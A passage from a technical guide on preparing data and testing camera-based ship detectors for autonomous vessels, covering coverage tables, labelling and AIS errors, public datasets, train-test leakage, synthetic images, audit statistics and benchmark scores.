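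*Good practice in training set preparation for marine navigation systems* (Khatry and Thompson, 2021), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, groups its recommendations under transferability, coverage and accuracy. Adel and colleagues summarise them. Transferability is whether an existing dataset, or a network trained on it, suits the new ship. If the network doesn't quite fit, the maker can keep the layers that extract shapes and textures and retrain only the last ones, which takes fewer new pictures. Coverage includes variation within a type, such as the same kind of boat against different backgrounds or partly hidden. Accuracy applies to the image as well as the label, since a picture may be sharp enough to show that a vessel is there but not what kind it is.

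Adel and colleagues add that the ultimate measure of good practice is whether the trained model meets the system's requirements. That is true, but a model trained on data with a gap can still pass a test that has the same gap, so the maker has to look for gaps before testing.

### Counting the cells

A coverage table crosses the conditions in the ODD with one another and counts the vessels in each combination, or cell. The bearing sensor's ODD covers only cargo ships. Suppose that its maker extends it to the small craft that a coastal ship meets, and fits the 60-degree lens. The conditions could then be:

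- **Light:** ordinary daylight, low sun outside the picture, or low sun in the picture
- **Waves:** up to 0.5 metres, 0.5 to 1.25, or 1.25 to 2.5
- **Target:** cargo ship, fishing boat, sailing boat or kayak
- **Range:** under half a mile, half a mile to one, one to two, or two to five

This makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 144 cells, but some cover targets too far away for the camera. If the network needs ten pixels to recognise a target, it cannot recognise a 10-metre boat much beyond a mile or a 5-metre kayak much beyond half a mile. That leaves all four range bands for cargo ships, two each for fishing boats and sailing boats, and one for kayaks. These nine combinations of target and range, each in nine combinations of light and waves, make 81 cells.

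Now suppose that the maker has 100,000 labelled vessels. Ordinary daylight accounts for 85% of them and low sun in the picture for 3%. The lowest waves account for 70% and the highest for 5%. If light, waves and traffic varied independently, 36 of the 81 cells would look like this:

| Target and range in miles | Ordinary light, low waves | Low sun in picture, low waves | Ordinary light, high waves | Low sun in picture, high waves |
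|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship, under 0.5 | 5,950 | 210 | 425 | 15 |
| Cargo ship, 0.5–1 | 11,900 | 420 | 850 | 30 |
| Cargo ship, 1–2 | 17,850 | 630 | 1,275 | 45 |
| Cargo ship, 2–5 | 17,850 | 630 | 1,275 | 45 |
| Fishing boat, under 0.5 | 1,785 | 63 | 128 | 5 |
| Fishing boat, 0.5–1 | 2,380 | 84 | 170 | 6 |
| Sailing boat, under 0.5 | 714 | 25 | 51 | 2 |
| Sailing boat, 0.5–1 | 952 | 34 | 68 | 2 |
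| Kayak, under 0.5 | 119 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The last column contains about ten fishing boats and no kayaks. The camera takes 15 images a second, so all ten fishing boats could be one boat filmed for less than a second. Radar is also most likely to lose a small boat in high waves, so the data are scarcest when the ship most needs the camera. A real data set would probably contain even fewer small craft in high waves, because they tend to stay in harbour in rough weather.

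More of the same sailing would fill these cells very slowly. To get 300 fishing boats in the last column, the maker would have to label nearly three million vessels. It would be much cheaper to charter several fishing boats on windy mornings and have them pass the camera with the sun behind them. The table should count separate vessels as well as pictures, since 300 pictures of one blue trawler are of little use for white ones.

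Even 81 cells leave out whether the target is end-on, whether there is land behind it, and whether salt has dried on the lens. Two more conditions with three values each would make 729 cells, and nobody will fill them all. Which cells to merge should depend on the hazard analysis. A cargo ship at four miles probably doesn't need separate cells for each wave height, but a fishing boat does.

### Describing the data so that someone else can collect it

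The approving authority needs to know what the training data look like, because it has to find comparable pictures that the manufacturer has not used. Koch and colleagues propose describing the data in a matrix. Each row is an image, and each column is a property with a stated type and range of values, such as the weather, the light, the type of ship and its position in the picture. The table below shows what a few rows might look like for the bearing sensor, with voyage and range columns added to the properties that Koch and colleagues list.

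| Image | Voyage | Light | Waves | Target | Range | Box, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000417 | 12 | Low sun in picture | 1.8 m | Fishing boat | 0.7 miles | 17 wide, 6 high |
| 000418 | 12 | Low sun in picture | 1.8 m | None | – | – |
| 031902 | 40 | Ordinary | 0.3 m | Cargo ship | 3 miles | 81 wide, 10 high |

The manufacturer then summarises the columns. Koch and colleagues want to know which types of ship occur and how often, how many images show no ship, and whether some types are rarer in some conditions. A coverage table would show the last of these, and anyone with the matrix can produce one by counting rows.

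The authority first compares the matrix's columns with the ODD. If the ODD limits the wave height and the matrix has no column for waves, the audit stops until the manufacturer supplies one. The authority then obtains its own pictures and shows samples to the manufacturer, who can point out where they differ from the intended meaning of the description. This catches misunderstandings, but it also gives the manufacturer a chance to argue for removing difficult pictures from the test. A manufacturer who objects to pictures with spray on the lens should have to exclude spray from the ODD, where the shipowner will see the exclusion.

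In a note, Bureau Veritas asks for a record of each dataset as a whole, including its origin, the reason for choosing it, earlier processing, usage rights and possible biases. In the note's worked example, one dataset consists mostly of daylight pictures and another has few small vessels. The note lists ten dimensions of data quality, from completeness to real-world representation, but the provider sets the conditions for each, and there is no minimum number of night pictures or small vessels.

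The example also shows why somebody has to read these records critically, because a complete record can describe an irrelevant dataset. The stated reason for choosing the example's 50,000 images is that they suit "ship detection in high-resolution optical remote sensing images". Remote sensing images normally come from satellites or aircraft, whereas the system in the example uses cameras and other sensors at sea.

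### When the labels are wrong

People disagree about what they see in images of distant boats. *ABOShips* (2021), the paper on the Finnish dataset, reports that labellers with different backgrounds interpreted some types of vessel differently. The researchers corrected the labels with software that followed each object from one labelled frame to the next, then ran it through the frames in reverse to catch errors. The reverse pass is especially useful for small boats, because a labeller who can clearly see a boat at 0.3 miles can trace it back to the frames at one mile, where it was a grey smudge that nobody would have labelled.

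In *WUTDet*, Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) avoided the disagreement over types by labelling every vessel "ship". Several people labelled the images, further rounds of checking removed errors, and experts inspected a random sample. The single label suits detection, but a network trained with it cannot learn to tell a fishing boat from a tanker.

The labelling rules also have to suit the product. In *WUTDet*, the box around a partly hidden ship covers only the visible part. That is reasonable for counting ships, but a bearing sensor takes its bearing from the middle of the box. If another vessel hides half of a 200-metre ship side-on a mile away, the middle of the box is about 1.5° from the middle of the ship, which exceeds the sensor's total error limit of about 1°.

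Having two people label the same pictures independently gives a rough estimate of how many boats both missed. Suppose one finds 950 boats and the other 940, with 900 in common. The second labeller found 900 of the first one's 950 boats, or about 95%. If that rate holds for all boats, the pictures contain about 992. The two labellers together found 990, so they missed about two. That is about two in 1,000, twice the miss rate that the test is supposed to verify. The true number missed is probably higher, because both people tend to overlook the same low grey hulls.

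The detector also tends to miss the boats that labellers miss. The test doesn't count these misses, but it records a false alarm if the detector finds an unlabelled boat. Labelling errors can therefore make a weak detector look better and a good one look worse. When the permitted error rate is very low, a person should review every apparent false alarm, and testers should arrange for known boats to be present in the most dangerous test conditions.

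### AIS as ground truth

AIS can provide ready-made labels, and Koch and colleagues suggest it as one reference for the sensor's bearings. But these labels can be wrong in several ways, even when nobody has deliberately falsified the data.

Holst, Gülsoylu and Frintrop (2025), in *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data to Create a 6D Pose*, measured how often AIS messages were correctly matched to vessels in camera images. They set up a camera beside the Elbe in Hamburg, used a detector to draw boxes around the vessels in the images, and calculated where each AIS position should appear. An algorithm then paired the boxes with the messages. The researchers checked the pairs by hand in 500 randomly chosen images, which showed 581 vessels.

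| Result | Vessels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the right AIS message | 410 | 70.6% |
| Matched to another ship's message or otherwise wrongly | 24 | 4.1% |
| Not matched, because there was no usable AIS data | 139 | 23.9% |
| Not matched for other reasons | 8 | 1.4% |

Without checking, 24 of the 434 labels (5.5%) taken from the matches would have been wrong. Some of these errors also came from missing AIS data, because the algorithm matched a vessel that had no AIS message with its neighbour's message.

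The 23.9% includes some vessels that had a transmitter. Holst and colleagues used only Class A messages, which come mainly from larger commercial vessels, so a small boat with a Class B transmitter counted as having no AIS. The figure also includes vessels whose messages were missed by the receiver or had no heading. All the results come from one stretch of river, with most vessels 150 to 400 metres away. *Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications* (2023) shows how much the location matters. It reports that only 24.48% of the matches for its worst camera, a panning one far from the river with no rain cover, were correct when checked against photographs on a ship-tracking website.

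Vessels missing from the labels do the most harm in a test. If AIS supplies the only labels, failing to detect a fishing boat without a transmitter does not lower the score. The test then leaves out the vessels that the ship most needs a camera to detect.

The position in a message can also be out of date. Holst and colleagues worked with messages up to ten seconds old. A ship at 15 knots covers 77 metres in that time, which can shift its bearing by 2.4° when seen from one mile away. Software can estimate the ship's current position by projecting it forward along its last known heading, but this works badly during a turn. The gaps between messages are much longer in stored records. *Enhancing Maritime Situational Awareness through End-to-End Onboard Raw Data Analysis* (2024), which used AIS to label satellite images, reports that data providers typically keep one message every several minutes.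 In five minutes the same ship travels 1.25 miles.

The reported position is also offset from the middle of the ship, because it is the position of the antenna. On a 200-metre ship with the antenna 30 metres from the stern, the offset is 70 metres, which can cause a bearing error of 2.2° at one mile. The message includes the distances from the antenna to the bow, stern and sides, so software can correct for this. But these distances are static data that somebody typed in, and if that person swapped the bow and stern distances, the correction doubles the error to 4.3°.

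A tester therefore cannot use raw AIS data to show that bearings are accurate to 1°. The tester can get a better reference by chartering a boat, recording its position every second with a survey-grade satellite receiver, and recording the test ship's position and heading equally well. AIS is still useful for suggesting labels for a person to check and for finding large ships that the labellers missed.

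### What the public datasets contain

Most makers will start from the many existing sets of pictures. The figures in the table come from a review by Trinh and colleagues, which runs to mid-2024, and, for the newer sets, from Liang and colleagues and Holst and colleagues.

| Dataset | Images | Place | Main gap for the bearing sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMD (2017) | About 17,000 video frames | Singapore | More than nine in ten frames come from the shore |
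| SeaShips (2018) | 31,455, of which 7,000 are public | Chinese harbours | Only 0.16% of the vessels in the public part are small in the picture |
| ABOShips (2021) | 9,880 | Sea off Finland | One region |
| MODS (2022) | 8,175 | Sea off Slovenia | Only three types of object |
| Kolomverse (2022) | 2.15 million | Sea off Korea | Limited access |
| SeaSAW (2023) | 1.9 million | United States and Europe | Not openly available |
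| WaterScenes (2023) | 54,120 | Chinese rivers and lakes | No open sea |
| BONK-Pose (2025) | 3,753 | River Elbe, Hamburg | Vessels close by and mostly side-on |
| WUTDet (2026) | 100,576 | Waters around Zhoushan, China | No pictures of empty sea |

Some recent sets combine cameras with other sensors. WaterScenes includes radar, and *MULTIAQUA* (2025) presents another multimodal set, for labelling images pixel by pixel.

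More than half of the 38 datasets that Trinh and colleagues reviewed come from three countries, with ten from China and five each from the United States and Slovenia. A maker that needs images of wooden fishing boats from West Africa will probably have to take them itself. The largest datasets are the hardest to obtain, and a dataset's licence may forbid commercial use.

WUTDet is the most useful of the newer sets for ship-mounted cameras. Most of its images were taken from a 35-metre supply vessel over three months, and 35% of its ships cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, which is closer to what a lookout sees than the large ships in SeaShips. However, Liang and colleagues removed all images without ships, so nobody can use the set to measure how often a detector reports a ship on an empty sea, or to train a network on images of empty sea.

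Fog and darkness are scarce in real maritime datasets, according to *MariData* (2026). WUTDet is a partial exception, with 3,380 fog images but only 578 low-light images in its validation and test sets. A "fog" label doesn't show how thick the fog was. Liang and colleagues write that fog made all their detectors worse, yet in their table every detector scores higher in fog than in normal conditions. The fog may have been thin, or the foggy scenes may have contained ships that were easier to detect. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) reports that benchmarks rarely record how badly the conditions degraded the image. If a sensor's ODD ends at five miles' visibility, the record has to give the visibility in miles.

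Public data are good for early training and for comparing designs, but they are a poor choice for an approval test because the manufacturer may have trained on them. Koch and colleagues want manufacturers to declare any public or commercial datasets they used, and authorities to avoid testing with them.

### Splitting one voyage between training and test

A network can memorise a particular boat, so testing it on boats from its training data overstates its accuracy. This happens easily with video. Suppose a fishing boat stays in view for ten minutes and the maker keeps one image every two seconds, which gives 300 images. A random split puts about 240 of them in the training set, 30 in the validation set (used for comparing versions during development) and 30 in the test set. For any test image, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the images taken two seconds before and after it is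 in the training set. The boat, the light and the clouds are practically the same in those two images.

If a voyage passes 20 boats and its images are split at random, the test set has about 600 images, but every boat in them also appears in the training set. If the network recognises familiar boats in 99% of images and unfamiliar ones in 85%, the measured miss rate will be 1%, but it will rise to 15% on the next voyage if all the boats are new.

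Gülsoylu and other researchers trained a ship detector on pictures from public webcams for *Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications*, and it scored 0.951 on such pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Holst and colleagues report that it scored 0.455 on their own pictures, about the same as a general-purpose detector with no special training on ships. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting video, because the scenes differed and the new labels included difficult objects such as half-hidden hulls. But it shows that a high score on familiar scenes can be a very poor predictor of performance on new ones.

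For WUTDet, Liang and colleagues took one frame every one to five seconds, removed very similar ones and split the rest into three sets, 80/10/10. They say they matched the sets for object size and scene complexity, but do not mention keeping all frames from a voyage in the same set. They also built a second test from several datasets to check how well detectors generalise, and found that training on WUTDet gave the best results. But part of this second test comes from the WUTDet test set, which gives detectors trained on WUTDet an advantage.

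Bureau Veritas states that the training set should not share instances with other datasets. A maker could argue that two successive frames showing the same vessel are different instances. The approval basis should therefore define an instance as a vessel and keep all pictures of a vessel in the same dataset.

Splitting the data by voyage alone is not enough, because the same ferry may pass every day and appear in both the training and test sets. In the pictures from the Elbe, ferries and tour boats appear repeatedly, while nearly 70 vessels appear only once. The maker should use names or radio identities to assign each vessel to only one set, and keep at least one whole stretch of coast for the test. It should split the data before making altered copies, or a brightened copy of a training picture may end up in the test set.

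A team that tries 50 versions of a network on the same test set and submits the best has partly fitted the network to that set. AMLAS therefore separates the developers' internal test data from the verification data, which is used only once the developers consider the model finished. An authority with its own pictures can enforce this separation by not giving them to the developers.

### Synthetic and augmented pictures

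Developers can make more images without going to sea in two ways, augmentation and synthesis. Augmentation alters real images, for example by darkening them or adding a boat, while synthesis creates new ones with a game engine or an image generator.

Both can provide data for cells that are otherwise hard to fill. A game engine can place a kayak in front of a low sun in two-metre waves as many times as needed, and it records the kayak's exact position, so there are no labelling errors. It can also repeat a scene with only the light changed. *MariData* points out that this is impossible with real pictures at sea, because the waves and floating objects will have moved by nightfall. A tester can compare the two simulated versions to isolate the effect of darkness.

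Augmented images have to show ships as they really look. Adel and colleagues want makers to examine augmented data as strictly as the originals, and to use only rotations that match the viewpoints expected in service. For a camera with a roll limit of 5°, a picture tilted by 40° is of little use. Mirroring is harmless for most daylight pictures, but at night it swaps a ship's red and green sidelights, so the ship appears to show its other side. Augmentation also adds no new vessels, so twenty altered copies of one boat count as one boat in the coverage table.

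There is little evidence on how well the results carry over to real pictures. Koch and colleagues cite research in which adding altered pictures to a training set improved a model more than training on purely synthetic ones. They assume without evidence that such augmented data are also better for testing than purely synthetic or purely real data. Trinh and colleagues left synthetic datasets out of their review because the gap between learning from synthetic and from real data remains a substantial research problem.

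Koch and colleagues nevertheless expect authorities to generate much of their test data, and illustrate this with pictures that the image generator DALL-E 2 produced from short descriptions, such as a fleet on the horizon in a storm. Image generators have become much more realistic since 2022, but their pictures still come with no true range, ship length or bearing. Someone has to label them by eye, and there is no real geometry to check the bearing module against, so a game engine is the better tool for that job.

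Neither kind of picture can establish real-world accuracy alone, because the test then contains only what its designers thought of and knew how to draw. In the Danish ferry trials, the detector mistook clouds and distant land for ships. A simulated sky without such clouds would have produced no false alarms, so the score would have overstated the detector's accuracy.

To find out how far to trust the synthetic pictures, the tester can run the frozen model on synthetic and real pictures from the same cells. Suppose that it misses 2% of synthetic fishing boats and 2.5% of real ones in calm water, but 4% and 12% in high waves. The simulation is then roughly right for calm water but far too easy for high waves, so its results for kayaks in high waves can't be trusted. If the miss rates also agree in the difficult cells, synthetic results can support a claim about a neighbouring cell with few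 real pictures. In either case, the maker can use failures on synthetic pictures to decide which real pictures to take.

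## Measuring whether the trained model meets its accuracy requirement

Testers can quickly run a frozen model on labelled pictures and count its mistakes. It is harder to infer from that count how accurate the model will be in service, because a test covers a few hundred or a few thousand vessels and the ship may meet many more.

### Running the black-box audit

In the audit that Koch and colleagues propose, the manufacturer hands over each module as a program that the authority can run without knowing how it works inside. For the ship-recognition module, the audit could go like this:

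1. The manufacturer deposits the frozen model with its confidence threshold and filter settings. The authority records a checksum, a short code computed from the files, which would reveal any later change.
2. The authority obtains pictures from every part of the operational design domain (ODD) and labels them.
3. It runs the module and counts the ships found, the ships missed and the false reports.
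4. It compares the counts with the agreed limits, for the ODD as a whole and for each condition in it.
5. It runs the module on pictures from outside the ODD and checks that the module gives no output.

The pictures must be new to the manufacturer. As Stach, Koch and colleagues note in a 2024 summary of the study, testing a model on its own training data overstates its accuracy. Koch and colleagues would let the authority reuse pictures from an earlier audit of a similar product, if it stored them with their ODD. Reuse saves money, but a manufacturer that fails may learn something about the pictures. The authority should therefore tell the manufacturer which conditions caused the failure but keep the pictures secret. Pictures taken after the model is deposited are the safest, because it cannot have learned from them.

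In the fifth step, "no output" must mean that the system sends a "not working" status message, not just an empty list of ships. The authority can then count how often the system wrongly stays on outside the ODD and how often it wrongly shuts down inside it.

Pictures taken at midnight make this test too easy for a daylight camera. Conditions close to the limit are more informative, and a tester can produce some of them artificially. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* gives a haze formula in which each point of a foggy picture is a mixture of the clear scene and the brightness of the fog. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, a boat one mile away keeps 55% of its contrast at five miles' visibility and 22% at two miles. The tester can thicken the fog over the same boat step by step and note whether the module shuts down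 before it starts to miss the boat, as a safe module would. The test still needs some real fog, because the formula leaves out effects such as a wet lens.

### What inspecting the model would add

Koch and colleagues argue that inspecting the model's internals would complicate certification and would work only for systems built from explicit rules, because nobody can follow the calculations in a neural network. This is a good reason not to decide whether a model passes by reading its parameters, but a weaker reason to ignore how the manufacturer built it, since development records can reveal faults that an output test would find only by luck. For example, the records might show that every kayak in the training set was photographed at the same beach, or that the software shrinks each picture from 2,592 pixels across to 640 before the network receives it, so that a boat ten pixels long becomes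 two or three pixels long.

The study's procedure already covers more than the model's outputs, because the manufacturer has to describe its training data. An authority could also ask to see the development records in confidence and use them to decide what to test most thoroughly. The output test should still decide whether the model passes, because good records do not show how often the model fails to detect a boat.

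Dong and colleagues get more information about a model, without examining its internals, by making many slightly altered versions of a picture and estimating how often the model gets them wrong. They consider a reliability figure unconvincing without such evidence, because learned models are notorious for failing after small changes to their input. Their method assesses classifiers, which name what is in a picture, so it would need to be adapted for detectors, which also have to locate the object.

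### What 1,250 cases show

The figures below are calculated from the study's invented results (980 ships found, 4 missed, 1 false report and 265 correct rejections). The limits in the last column assume that the cases are independent.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | One-sided 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 980 of 984 ships | 99.59% | At least 99.07% |
| Miss rate | 4 of 984 ships | 0.41% | At most 0.93% |
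| False-positive rate | 1 of 266 cases without a ship | 0.38% | At most 1.8% |
| Precision | 980 of 981 reports | 99.90% | At least 99.5% |

The upper limit is necessary because a camera can miss fewer ships in one test than it would on average. If its true miss rate were 0.93%, it would miss about nine ships on average in a test of this size, but four or fewer in one test out of 20. A true rate of 0.93% is therefore just compatible with the result, and the authority should compare that figure, not 0.41%, with the requirement. Even 0.93% is well within the study's pass mark of 5%, but the camera would exceed the maximum of one missed encounter in 1,000 that the risk calculation gave for fishing boats, even if every case were a separate encounter.

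Precision, the share of reports that are correct, depends on the mix of cases as well as on the camera. This test had more than three cases with a ship for every case without one, whereas most pictures taken at sea are empty. If only one case in 100 contained a ship, 10,000 cases would produce about 100 correct reports and 37 false ones. Precision would fall from 99.9% to 73% with the same camera. A manufacturer that quotes precision should therefore state how many of the test cases contained no ship.

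### If the pictures come from 20 encounters

The limits in the table are far too optimistic if the 984 pictures of ships show only 20 vessels, with about 49 pictures of each. The four misses could then mean very different things:

- **Four vessels missed once each.** The camera found each of them in the next picture, so it missed none of the 20 encounters. The 95% limit for the share of missed encounters is 14%.
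- **One vessel missed every time.** It appeared in only four pictures, and the camera never found it. The camera missed one encounter in 20, or 5%, and the limit is 22%.

The recall per picture is 99.6% in both cases.

If a tester has to work with pictures, a standard correction estimates how many independent ones they are worth:

*Effective number = pictures ÷ (1 + (pictures per encounter − 1) × correlation)*

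The correlation is 0 if errors on different pictures of the same vessel are independent, and 1 if the model gets either all pictures of a vessel right or all of them wrong. At a correlation of 0.1, the 984 pictures give as much information as about 170 independent ones, and at 0.5 as much as about 39. The tester can estimate the correlation from the test results, but 20 vessels are too few for a reliable estimate. Counting encounters instead of pictures avoids the problem, as long as the same few boats do not account for most of the encounters.

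### How many encounters a test needs

The best possible result is no misses at all, and even that proves only a limited amount. If the camera misses a share *p* of encounters, its chance of getting through *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 encounters without a miss, the tester can claim a miss rate below 1%. To claim a miss rate below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 such encounters.

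A test that allows no misses can also fail good cameras. The table shows how many encounters are needed to demonstrate a miss rate of one in 1,000 if the test allows a few misses, and how often a camera better than the requirement would pass.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 3,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% | 74% |
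| 1 | 4,750 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 65% | 97% |
| 4 | 9,150 | 81% | Over 99% |

A manufacturer whose camera is only slightly better than required should therefore pay for a longer test. The authority must set the number of encounters in advance. Otherwise the manufacturer could keep testing until the camera passed by chance.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A camera that misses exactly one encounter in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each of these tests by luck. In the procedure of Koch and colleagues, a system that fails is reworked and can be tested again. If the rework does not improve the camera, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The authority should count the attempts and require a longer test after each failure.

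The hypothetical coastal ship meets 500 fishing boats a year, so it would take six years to meet 3,000. A fleet of 20 such ships would need less than four months. The ships can record video with the same camera and mounting as the finished product, and the authority can run the frozen model on the recordings, so the product itself does not need to be on board. For kayaks, the risk calculation allowed one miss in 10,000 encounters. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 encounters, or 600 years for a ship that meets 50 kayaks a year.

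Sea trials will therefore not confirm that the camera meets the accuracy requirement for kayaks. The owner has to make that requirement less strict by reducing the risk in other ways, for example by adding an independent sensor or keeping the ship away from beaches. If such measures reduce the risk enough that the camera may miss 1% of encounters, a trial of 300 encounters without a miss is enough.

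### Weighting the conditions without hiding the worst

A test set usually contains more difficult pictures than the ship will meet, so its plain average is misleading. Dong and colleagues correct for this with the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. They divide the possible inputs into cells, estimate the failure rate in each and add the results:

*Overall failure rate = sum over all cells of (share of use × failure rate in the cell)*

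Their cells are small regions of similar images, but the same sum works for cells defined by weather and light. The figures below are invented results for fishing boats.

| Condition | Share of encounters at sea | Encounters in the test | Missed | Miss rate | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light, waves up to 1.25 m | 85% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary light, higher waves | 8% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 2.1% |
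| Low sun, waves up to 1.25 m | 6% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 3.4% |
| Low sun, higher waves | 1% | 200 | 24 | 12% | 16.5% |

The camera missed 40 of 2,200 boats, or 1.8%. When each condition is weighted by how often it occurs at sea, the miss rate is 0.4%, with an upper limit of about 0.6%. The weighted rate is the right one for estimating collisions per year, but it would be a poor basis for approval on its own because the camera misses about one boat in eight in low sun and higher waves. That combination makes up 1% of encounters but 30% of the expected misses.

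The report should therefore give the weighted rate and the rate for each condition, and the approval basis should set a limit for both. If the camera fails only in the worst condition, the manufacturer can remove that condition from the ODD, as long as an instrument can detect when the ship enters it.

The weights can be wrong too. On a route where the ship heads west every evening, low sun might account for 35% of encounters instead of 7%. If the mix of waves stayed roughly the same, the weighted miss rate would more than triple, to 1.3%, with the same camera and software. Dong and colleagues assume in their basic method that the available data reflect real use, but they warn that this assumption often fails because developers collect balanced training sets. For a ship, the weights should come from traffic surveys and weather records for the intended route, and developers should recalculate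 the miss rate for each new route.

Dong and colleagues also distinguish tests that estimate reliability from tests that try to find as many failures as possible. The second kind is useful for improving a detector. But if a tester searched for difficult pictures and the detector failed on 200 of them, dividing 200 by the number of pictures tested would not give its miss rate at sea.

### How good current detectors are

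Public benchmarks from 2026 show where ship detectors are weak, but few of their scores are miss rates. The usual score, average precision, combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds. Many benchmarks also average it over ten thresholds for how closely the detector's box must overlap the labelled one. A score of 70% therefore does not mean that the detector finds 70% of ships.

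Liang and colleagues trained 20 detectors on their pictures from the waters around Zhoushan and tested them on about 10,000 others from the same collection. For the results by weather and light condition, they combined the test and validation pictures. The table shows average precision for the best detector overall, DEIM-D-FINE-S, and for YOLOX-S, which scored lower but ran about twice as fast.

| Test pictures | DEIM-D-FINE-S | YOLOX-S |
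|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | 67.6% |
| Large ships, over 96 × 96 pixels in area | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Small ships, under 32 × 32 pixels in area | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Normal conditions | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| Glare | 70.7% | 66.6% |
| Fog | 72.9% | 69.9% |
| Low light | 72.9% | 69.8% |
| Rain | 65.5% | 60.5% |
| Mixed pictures from three datasets | 46.3% | 42.2% |

A vessel's size in pixels matters much more than glare in these results. Rain is the only condition that clearly lowers the scores, but the pictures in each group show different ships at different distances, so an applicant should compare conditions for vessels of similar size.

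Input resolution also has a large effect on accuracy. One detector, VMamba-T with Faster R-CNN, scored 3.7% on small ships with images of 640 by 640 pixels and 34.5% with 1333 by 800, but its speed fell from 7.9 images a second to 3. A test at full resolution on a powerful computer is therefore weak evidence of the accuracy of a product that shrinks its images to keep up with the camera.

The fall from 71.8% to 46.3% on the mixed set is a concern for any ship that changes its trading area, especially since it occurred even though some of the mixed pictures came from the familiar Zhoushan collection. Even for large ships, the best detector's score fell from 88.4% to 49.6%. Differences in labelling may explain part of the decline, but the rest suggests that a detector approved in one region needs to be tested again in another.

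Liang and colleagues also report a recall of 29.4% for a detector called Hyper-YOLO-S and conclude that it misses many ships. But they give its average precision as 63.1%, and average precision cannot meaningfully exceed recall when both come from the same detections. One of the two figures is probably an error or follows a different counting rule. An authority that receives only summary scores cannot resolve such a contradiction, so it should ask for the list of detections.

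*4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports on five competitions that ended in March 2026. In one, the software had to process at least 30 pictures a second on a small onboard device. The winning entry found 69.7% of moving obstacles such as boats, buoys and swimmers, and 62.6% of its detections were correct. Another entry found 75.8%, but only 32.1% of its detections were correct. These figures are for single pictures, and many of the obstacles are tiny, so the share of obstacles missed is not the share a ship would hit. Even so, the results are far from one missed encounter in 1,000, and an applicant would have to show how tracking over time and other sensors close the gap.

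Detecting moving obstacles is much harder at night than by day, even with extra sensors. In a competition on the MULTIAQUA images, the software could use thermal images and laser ranging as well as an ordinary camera. The scores measure the overlap between the area the software marked as moving obstacles and the area people had labelled as such.

| Entry | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' reference | 70.1% | 37.0% |
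| First place | 78.8% | 35.4% |
| Second place | 70.3% | 7.4% |
| Third place | 60.7% | 13.5% |

The daytime pictures had public labels and the night ones did not, so part of the drop may come from tuning to the known answers. In another competition, on matching buoys to the chart, the winner's overall score fell from 0.885 on pictures with public labels to 0.765 on a private test. The organisers also could not reproduce the fourth-placed team's reported score. These results support having the authority run the test itself on pictures it keeps secret.

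Thermal cameras help at night, but small objects remain the main difficulty. In the thermal competition, 63% of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and the typical buoy or similar object measured about 8 by 19 pixels. The winner reached an average precision of 48.7%, compared with 31.4% for the organisers' simple detector. It combined six models and took two to three minutes per picture. In that time, two ships closing at 30 knots come at least a mile nearer.

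The winner had also trained on the 381 test pictures, using its own detections as labels, which would disqualify a product in a black-box audit. The third-placed team gained more from correcting inconsistent labels of wind turbines than any team did from any other single technique. This suggests that a manufacturer with a weak result should check its labels before trying a bigger model.

### What a confidence score is worth

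A detector attaches a confidence score to each report. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 reports with that score are right. To check this, a tester groups the reports by score and counts how many in each group are right. If only 150 of 200 reports scored around 0.9 are real ships, the detector is overconfident. Scores from different detectors are not comparable. Liang and colleagues used default display thresholds that ranged from 0.25 for some detectors to 0.60 for another.

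Becktor and colleagues studied this problem for the GreenHopper, a Danish ferry intended to cross the Limfjord at Aalborg autonomously. They point out that the usual last step of a neural network turns its raw outputs into numbers that look like probabilities but are often too high. A simple remedy is to divide all the raw outputs by a constant before that step, using separate labelled pictures to choose the constant. The scores then better match how often the network is right, and the highest-scoring label stays the same.

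Calibration corrects only the confidence scores of objects that the detector reports, so a perfectly calibrated detector can still miss half the fishing boats. For collision avoidance, choosing a confidence threshold that keeps missed vessels acceptably low is more useful than calibration.

A method called conformal risk control does this with a guarantee. The manufacturer lowers the threshold until the number of misses on a separate calibration set is small enough:

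*(misses + 1) ÷ (vessels in the calibration set + 1) ≤ permitted miss rate*

With 199 vessels and a permitted rate of 5%, the threshold may cause at most nine misses. For a permitted rate of one in 1,000, the manufacturer needs at least 999 vessels and no misses. This is fewer than the 3,000 vessels that the rule of three requires because the guarantee is weaker: it holds on average over many possible calibration sets, while the rule of three gives 95% confidence about one model. The method is therefore good for choosing the threshold, which the authority should then test on other encounters.

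*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) extends the idea from the confidence threshold to the box's position and the object's label. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on road vehicles, describes two limits of such methods that matter equally at sea. Many adjust only the boxes or labels of objects the detector has already found, so their guarantee does not cover missed objects. The sequential method in the 2025 paper covers missed objects, but it sets no limit on false alarms, which increase as the threshold falls.

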